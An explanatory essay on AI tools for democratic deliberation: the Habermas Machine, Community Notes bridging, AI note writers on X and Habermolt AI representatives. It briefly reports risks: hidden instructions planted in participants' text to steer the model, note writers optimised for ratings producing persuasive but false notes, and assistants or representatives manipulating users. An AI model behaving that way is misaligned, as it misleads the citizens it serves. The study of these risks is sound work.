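The Habermas Machine does not check facts, so ill-informed opinions can produce an ill-informed statement. The virtual assembly also left out the expert testimony that a citizens' assembly normally hears. Tessler and colleagues say the machine should be one part of a larger process, with carefully selected participants and other safeguards. In the 2025 essay, they suggest adding an AI assistant that answers questions from a vetted set of sources, but warn that the assistant could manipulate people or steer them to a conclusion. The experiments do not show how well this combination would work.

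*Science* published the study alongside a commentary by Nyhan and Titiunik, *Public opinion alone won't save democracy* (2024). In *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, the philosophers Lazar and Manuali (2024) doubt that results like these would carry over to real politics. They think people may approve a generated statement because it is vague enough to hide their disagreement. Participants in such studies also have little at stake and good reason to cooperate. In a real dispute, Lazar and Manuali expect people to sort compromise proposals along party lines. They also doubt that politics lacks proposals.

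The outside panel found the machine's statements more informative than the mediators', which partly answers the charge of vagueness. Tessler, Bakker and their co-authors admit that larger groups might get short, bland texts. They have no comparable evidence about higher-stakes discussions, because none of the groups was making a binding decision.

Higher stakes would also give people a reason to cheat. Tessler and colleagues say that participants must be prepared to contribute in good faith. Rankings help a little, because nobody can gain influence by giving a rival statement an extremely low score. But the machine predicts those rankings from what people write, so someone could still exaggerate their opinion to shift the statement in their favor. Lazar and Manuali add that people could hide instructions to the language model in their text. The experiments cannot show how well such tactics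 would work, because participants had little to gain from them.

### Whether losers would accept the result

Lazar and Manuali's strongest objection is that when a language model writes the result, people who dislike it cannot inspect or reproduce the decision, whereas the losers of a majority vote can see how they lost.

This is only partly true of the Habermas Machine. The Schulze method is public, and anyone can check its arithmetic. Participants' real rankings also decide which of the displayed statements wins. But predicted votes determine which statements participants see, so if the reward model misjudges someone, a draft that person would have liked may never reach the group. Tessler, Bakker and their co-authors suggest showing people their predicted preferences and letting them correct mistakes. That would answer much of the objection if people had time to do it.

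A second 2026 experiment co-authored by Bakker tested a similar idea without group statements. Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, had 181 Americans vote on proposals such as a $30 minimum wage, then told all of them that the decision had gone against them. Some had first given a 45-minute interview to an AI about their lives and views. Some saw a chart of other participants' predicted support for each proposal and could listen to recordings of them describing their experiences. The predictions matched people's stated positions 82% of the time, and users could correct the predictions about themselves.

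Among people who had not given an interview, the chart increased trust in the decision by 0.71 standard deviations and understanding of it by 0.77. Willingness to comply rose by 0.34, though this result is less certain. Support for the policies did not measurably change.

The chart increased trust much less among people who had been interviewed, by about 0.18 standard deviations. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these participants felt more invested and so reacted worse to losing. This is a problem for the design because the chart is built from interviews, so in real use everyone it represents would have been interviewed.

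## Larger publics: Community Notes, AI representatives and democracy

The Habermas Machine worked with groups of about five people, whereas a town has thousands. The political scientist James Fishkin argues that democracies face a trilemma because they struggle to combine mass participation, an equal say for everyone, and careful deliberation. A national vote gives everyone an equal say but doesn't require discussion. Online forums let huge numbers of people argue, but those with the most time or the best organisation tend to dominate. A citizens' assembly offers equality and deliberation but leaves out nearly everyone.

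In their 2025 essay, Tessler, Bakker and their co-authors suggest merging statements in layers as a partial solution. In their example, 1,000 residents sit at 100 virtual tables of ten. The Habermas Machine writes a group statement for each table, then looks for agreement among the tables in each of ten clusters, and finally among the clusters. Language models can now read far more text at once than in 2022, so they may not need the layers to handle the volume. The layers would still help people check the result, because a resident can compare a statement with ten opinions but not with a thousand.

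This is only a proposal, and its authors say it needs testing. The closest precedent they cite is a 2021 experiment in which a version of GPT-3 summarised whole books by summarising sections and then summarising the summaries, which does not show what would happen to minorities. If every layer followed its majority, 216 of the 1,000 people could decide the result (six at each of six tables in each of six clusters). A view held by two people at every table would have 200 supporters and could still be lost in the first round. Critiques might prevent this, since they moved statements towards the minority in the *Science* study, but errors could also build up from one layer to the next.

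### How bridging works

Community Notes, a fact-checking programme on the social network X, collects judgements from a large public with little deliberation. Volunteers write short notes, usually with sources, on posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a think-tank study from June 2026, drew on enrolment records for 1.4 million participants.

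X shows a note to everyone only if it wins support from raters who usually disagree with one another, which is what bridging means. X was still called Twitter, and the programme Birdwatch, when Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, published the scoring model. It predicts how person *u* will rate note *n*, where 1 is helpful and 0 is not:

predicted rating = μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

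Here μ is how generous raters are in general, and *i*ᵤ is how generous this person is. The last term is the match between the person's viewpoint, *f*ᵤ, and the note's slant, *f*ₙ. The note's score is *i*ₙ alone, its general helpfulness after the other terms are accounted for. The system estimates all these numbers together, without raters stating their politics, by choosing the ones that best reproduce their ratings.

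Suppose μ is 0.4 and all raters are equally generous (*i*ᵤ = 0). Eight of the ten raters have a viewpoint of +1, and the other two have a viewpoint of −1.

| Note | General helpfulness | Slant | Rating from +1 | Rating from −1 | Average of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.4 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The two notes have the same average rating, but B scores 0.4 and A only 0.1, because the model attributes most of A's support to the viewpoint of the people who rated it. The real system also pulls every score towards zero, and a note needs many ratings to overcome this.

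Bridging requires less agreement than a group statement does, since X can show a note that many individuals dislike. It also depends on which disagreements the model detects. On X, the viewpoint number mostly tracks the divide between left and right, so a note has to appeal to both sides. A note about an illness would not specifically need the approval of patients who found it insulting if their objection had nothing to do with politics.

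Community Notes have a good record so far, though broad approval does not make a note true. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites two outside studies. One found 97% of a sample of notes on Covid-19 and vaccines entirely accurate, and the other found that reposts dropped 46% once a note appeared. Miller and the other authors all work on Community Notes, so their own results deserve more caution than those of the outside studies.

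### Supernotes

In 2024, Soham De, Bakker, Jay Baxter and Martin Saveski found that 91% of the posts for which someone had proposed a note had none on display. They designed Supernotes so that some of the volunteers' work would reach the public. A language model reads the notes proposed for a post and writes many candidates that combine them. A second model, trained on millions of past ratings, predicts which candidate a diverse set of raters would find most helpful. This is close to the 2022 design, with X's raters in place of a small group.

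In a test on 100 posts, participants preferred the Supernote to the best existing note 75.2% of the time and rated it as clearer and less argumentative. In a follow-up, participants found Supernotes more helpful than ordinary AI summaries of the proposed notes, which suggests that choosing among candidates mattered as well as good writing. But the participants were recruited for an experiment and were not volunteers on X. Supernotes also need existing notes to combine, so they can't help with posts that have none.

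### Letting AI write and people decide

The next proposal removed that limit. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, argue that people trust Community Notes because of who rates the notes, not who writes them. They would therefore let both people and AI write notes, but only people rate them. Bakker is the senior author, and three of the co-authors work on Community Notes at X.

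The ratings would also train the AI writer. A reward model would predict how different types of users would rate a draft. The bridging formula would turn those predictions into an expected helpfulness score, which would be the reward in reinforcement learning. The proposal's name for this is reinforcement learning from community feedback.

Li and colleagues warn that a model that learns to maximise helpfulness ratings may write persuasive but false notes, backed by an impressive set of sources. It may also settle on a bland style that offends nobody, so they suggest rewarding some novelty too. They also warn that people may lose interest in writing notes if AI always writes them first, and perhaps in rating them as well. Even if volunteers stay, AI can produce more notes than they have time to rate.

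### AI-written notes on X

X admitted its first AI writer to Community Notes in September 2025. A year later, it was showing 86% more notes a day, counting those written by people and by AI.

For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), Li and Bakker ran their own AI note writer on X for three months from November 2025. Grok, the language model associated with X, searched for evidence, and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini decided whether a post needed a note and wrote it. Li and Bakker compared the 1,614 notes their system published with 1,332 notes by people on the same set of posts. X labels AI notes, so raters could tell them apart.

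Politically neutral raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher than the human notes on a scale from 0 to 1, and left-leaning raters did much the same. The gap was only about 0.01 among right-leaning raters. Under Li and Bakker's main model, people well to the right would on average rate the human notes higher. Most of the AI notes' advantage comes from the left and centre, although Li and Bakker describe these notes as more popular across the political spectrum.

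X nevertheless showed a smaller share of the AI notes (13.1%) than of the human notes (18.0%). Timing is probably part of the reason. AI writers could see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so their notes tended to arrive later and received a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for human notes. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher than the human notes (0.21 compared with 0.18). But 36.6% of the unfavourable ratings of AI notes included the tag "not needed", compared with 25.7% for human notes. AI notes often received this tag because the AI had taken a joke or an opinion literally.

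R Street looked at all AI writers from September 2025 to March 2026 and found the opposite pattern, with X showing 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human notes. This comparison is less fair to people, who can write about any post, while AI writers choose from posts that users have already flagged. Li and Bakker's is the better guide to quality because it compares notes on the same posts.

AI writing has since become much more concentrated. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of the notes on display, according to the news site Indicator, which described the people behind such accounts as hobbyists and researchers. By June, a single AI writer belonging to X was producing 52% of the notes on display. Miller and colleagues call it the Community Writer. Its main model learned from what raters had found helpful, much as in the 2025 proposal, though they do not describe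 the training method in detail.

The Community Writer partly solves the problem of overworked raters. It accounted for 41% of proposed notes but used only 22% of all ratings. One model predicts which posts will probably get a note, others reject weak drafts, and another deletes published notes that look likely to fail, sometimes after only three or four ratings.

Users make the final decision about which notes X shows, as Miller and colleagues stress, but X uses models to choose which of the Community Writer's drafts people get to rate, and these models can withdraw a note before a broad set of raters has seen it. Outsiders can take part under the same entry rules, but only 19 of the 65 AI accounts that began the admission process were still active. Even if it never rates a note, a platform that writes half the visible notes has more influence than the 2025 proposal seems to account for.

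AI has not obviously stopped people from writing notes. R Street found that human output stayed between about 54,000 and 70,000 notes a month while AI output grew. Earlier, however, requests, contributors, notes and ratings had all fallen in the three months after Grok's launch, according to research reported by Indicator. The research did not establish that Grok was the cause. Newcomers have also become less likely to keep writing. In another analysis, Indicator found that 67% of those who wrote their first note in January 2024 wrote another within four months, compared with 54% of a later group.

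Since February 2026, X has also had people and AI write notes together. An AI drafts "collaborative notes" and rewrites them using contributors' suggestions, which resembles the critique stage of the Habermas Machine. In *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) studied all 19,146 versions up to early May. Suggestions generally made the notes more helpful, especially when they challenged a draft's main claim. Yet X showed these notes less often than notes by people or AI alone, seemingly in large part because they received too few ratings. Revising notes also takes up volunteers' limited time.

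Even a well-written note needs support from people with different viewpoints before X will show it. Renée DiResta (2026), in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, describes false claims that officials were rigging the ballot count in the Los Angeles mayoral election. The Associated Press, the state governor and law enforcement all disputed the claims, and both people and AI submitted notes, but none got enough support across viewpoints to be shown. This bridging requirement gives a note credibility with people who distrust official fact-checkers, but it also lets partisans block an accurate correction by continuing to disagree.

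### AI representatives

All these systems need people to take part, if only by rating something. An AI representative would act for someone who is absent. Bakker worked on this idea with Daniel Jarrett and others. They proposed judging a representative faithful if the group reaches the same outcome as it would have reached with the person there.

Low and colleagues put AI representatives into public use with Habermolt, a website that had 159 agents and 2,404 opinions by May 2026. Each agent interviews its user and keeps notes on their views. At intervals the user chooses, the agent looks through the open deliberations and joins those where it judges it knows enough, so the user may not know that a particular deliberation is happening. The agent then writes an opinion, ranks the candidate group statements and may add one of its own. The site picks the winner using the Schulze method and recalculates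 the result after every addition or edit.

The opinions that agents wrote without their users were suspiciously alike. Their similarity within a deliberation averaged 0.745, on a scale where identical texts score 1, compared with 0.649 for opinions written after an interview on the topic. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions began with "Technical safety governance is". Opinions from agents that users ran on other systems, presumably with a wider range of models, scored 0.747, so the cause is probably not a quirk of one model. Longer notes about the user did not make an agent's opinions more distinctive.

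Low and colleagues suggest that the opinions may partly reflect the model's own views, as the votes did when Fulay and colleagues had models vote as trustees. This is plausible, but only 33 of the opinions came from topic interviews, while Habermolt's agents wrote 766 without the user. People willing to be interviewed may also have had more distinctive views to begin with. By Jarrett and Bakker's standard, similar opinions matter only if they change what the group chooses, and the similarity scores don't measure that.

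Habermolt users could correct their agents, but of the 91 people whose agents had submitted an opinion, only 8 ever revised one, despite weekly emails pointing them to something to check. Some of the rest may have been satisfied, but others probably never looked, so the lack of corrections is poor evidence that the agents represented people accurately.

Low and colleagues also compared ten ways of producing a group statement, and concluded that statements which represent the participants well tend to be less useful for making policy. Two language models acted as judges, and their ratings differed sharply. When a model read all the opinions and wrote a specific proposal, one judge rated the proposal more representative than an ordinary summary in 26% of comparisons, and the other in 87%. By the second judge's scores, a specific statement loses little representativeness. Ratings from users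 would be more informative than either judge's.

### Benefits and dangers for democracy

Christopher Summerfield, Bakker and many co-authors considered AI's wider effects on democracy in *How Will Advanced AI Systems Impact Democracy?* (2024), which *Nature Human Behaviour* published in 2025. They expect AI to affect what citizens know when they make political choices, how elections and other democratic procedures work, and whether principles such as equality hold up. AI could inform citizens, help governments learn what citizens think, and help opponents find common ground. It could also spread falsehoods, disrupt elections and weaken trust in their results.

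A 2025 study with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, which Bakker co-authored, gives some support to the hope about common ground, this time outside the UK and during a war. Between April and July 2024, about 138 people took part in online dialogues that combined language models with bridging. They produced joint statements, including demands to world leaders, that at least 84% of participants on each side agreed with. However, the participants already worked for peace, so the result is weak evidence of whether the two wider publics would agree.

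Persuasion is the danger most closely tied to Bakker's methods. In a 2025 study in *Science*, Kobi Hackenburg, Summerfield and colleagues had almost 77,000 people in the UK discuss political issues with language models. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, but the methods that increased persuasion also tended to make its claims less accurate. The systems in this section are designed to win approval rather than to persuade, but a model can win approval by persuading people of something false.

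The 2026 field test on X is mildly reassuring. In unfavourable ratings, people tagged AI notes as incorrect about as often as human notes (24.0% compared with 22.6%), and the AI cited somewhat more reliable sources. But raters can only tag the errors they notice, and errors are harder to notice in a persuasive note.

An AI representative could influence its own user more directly, because it asks about their views and later shows them what the group decided. A Habermolt user might edit an opinion because the agent misrepresented them or because they have since changed their mind, and the site cannot distinguish between the two.
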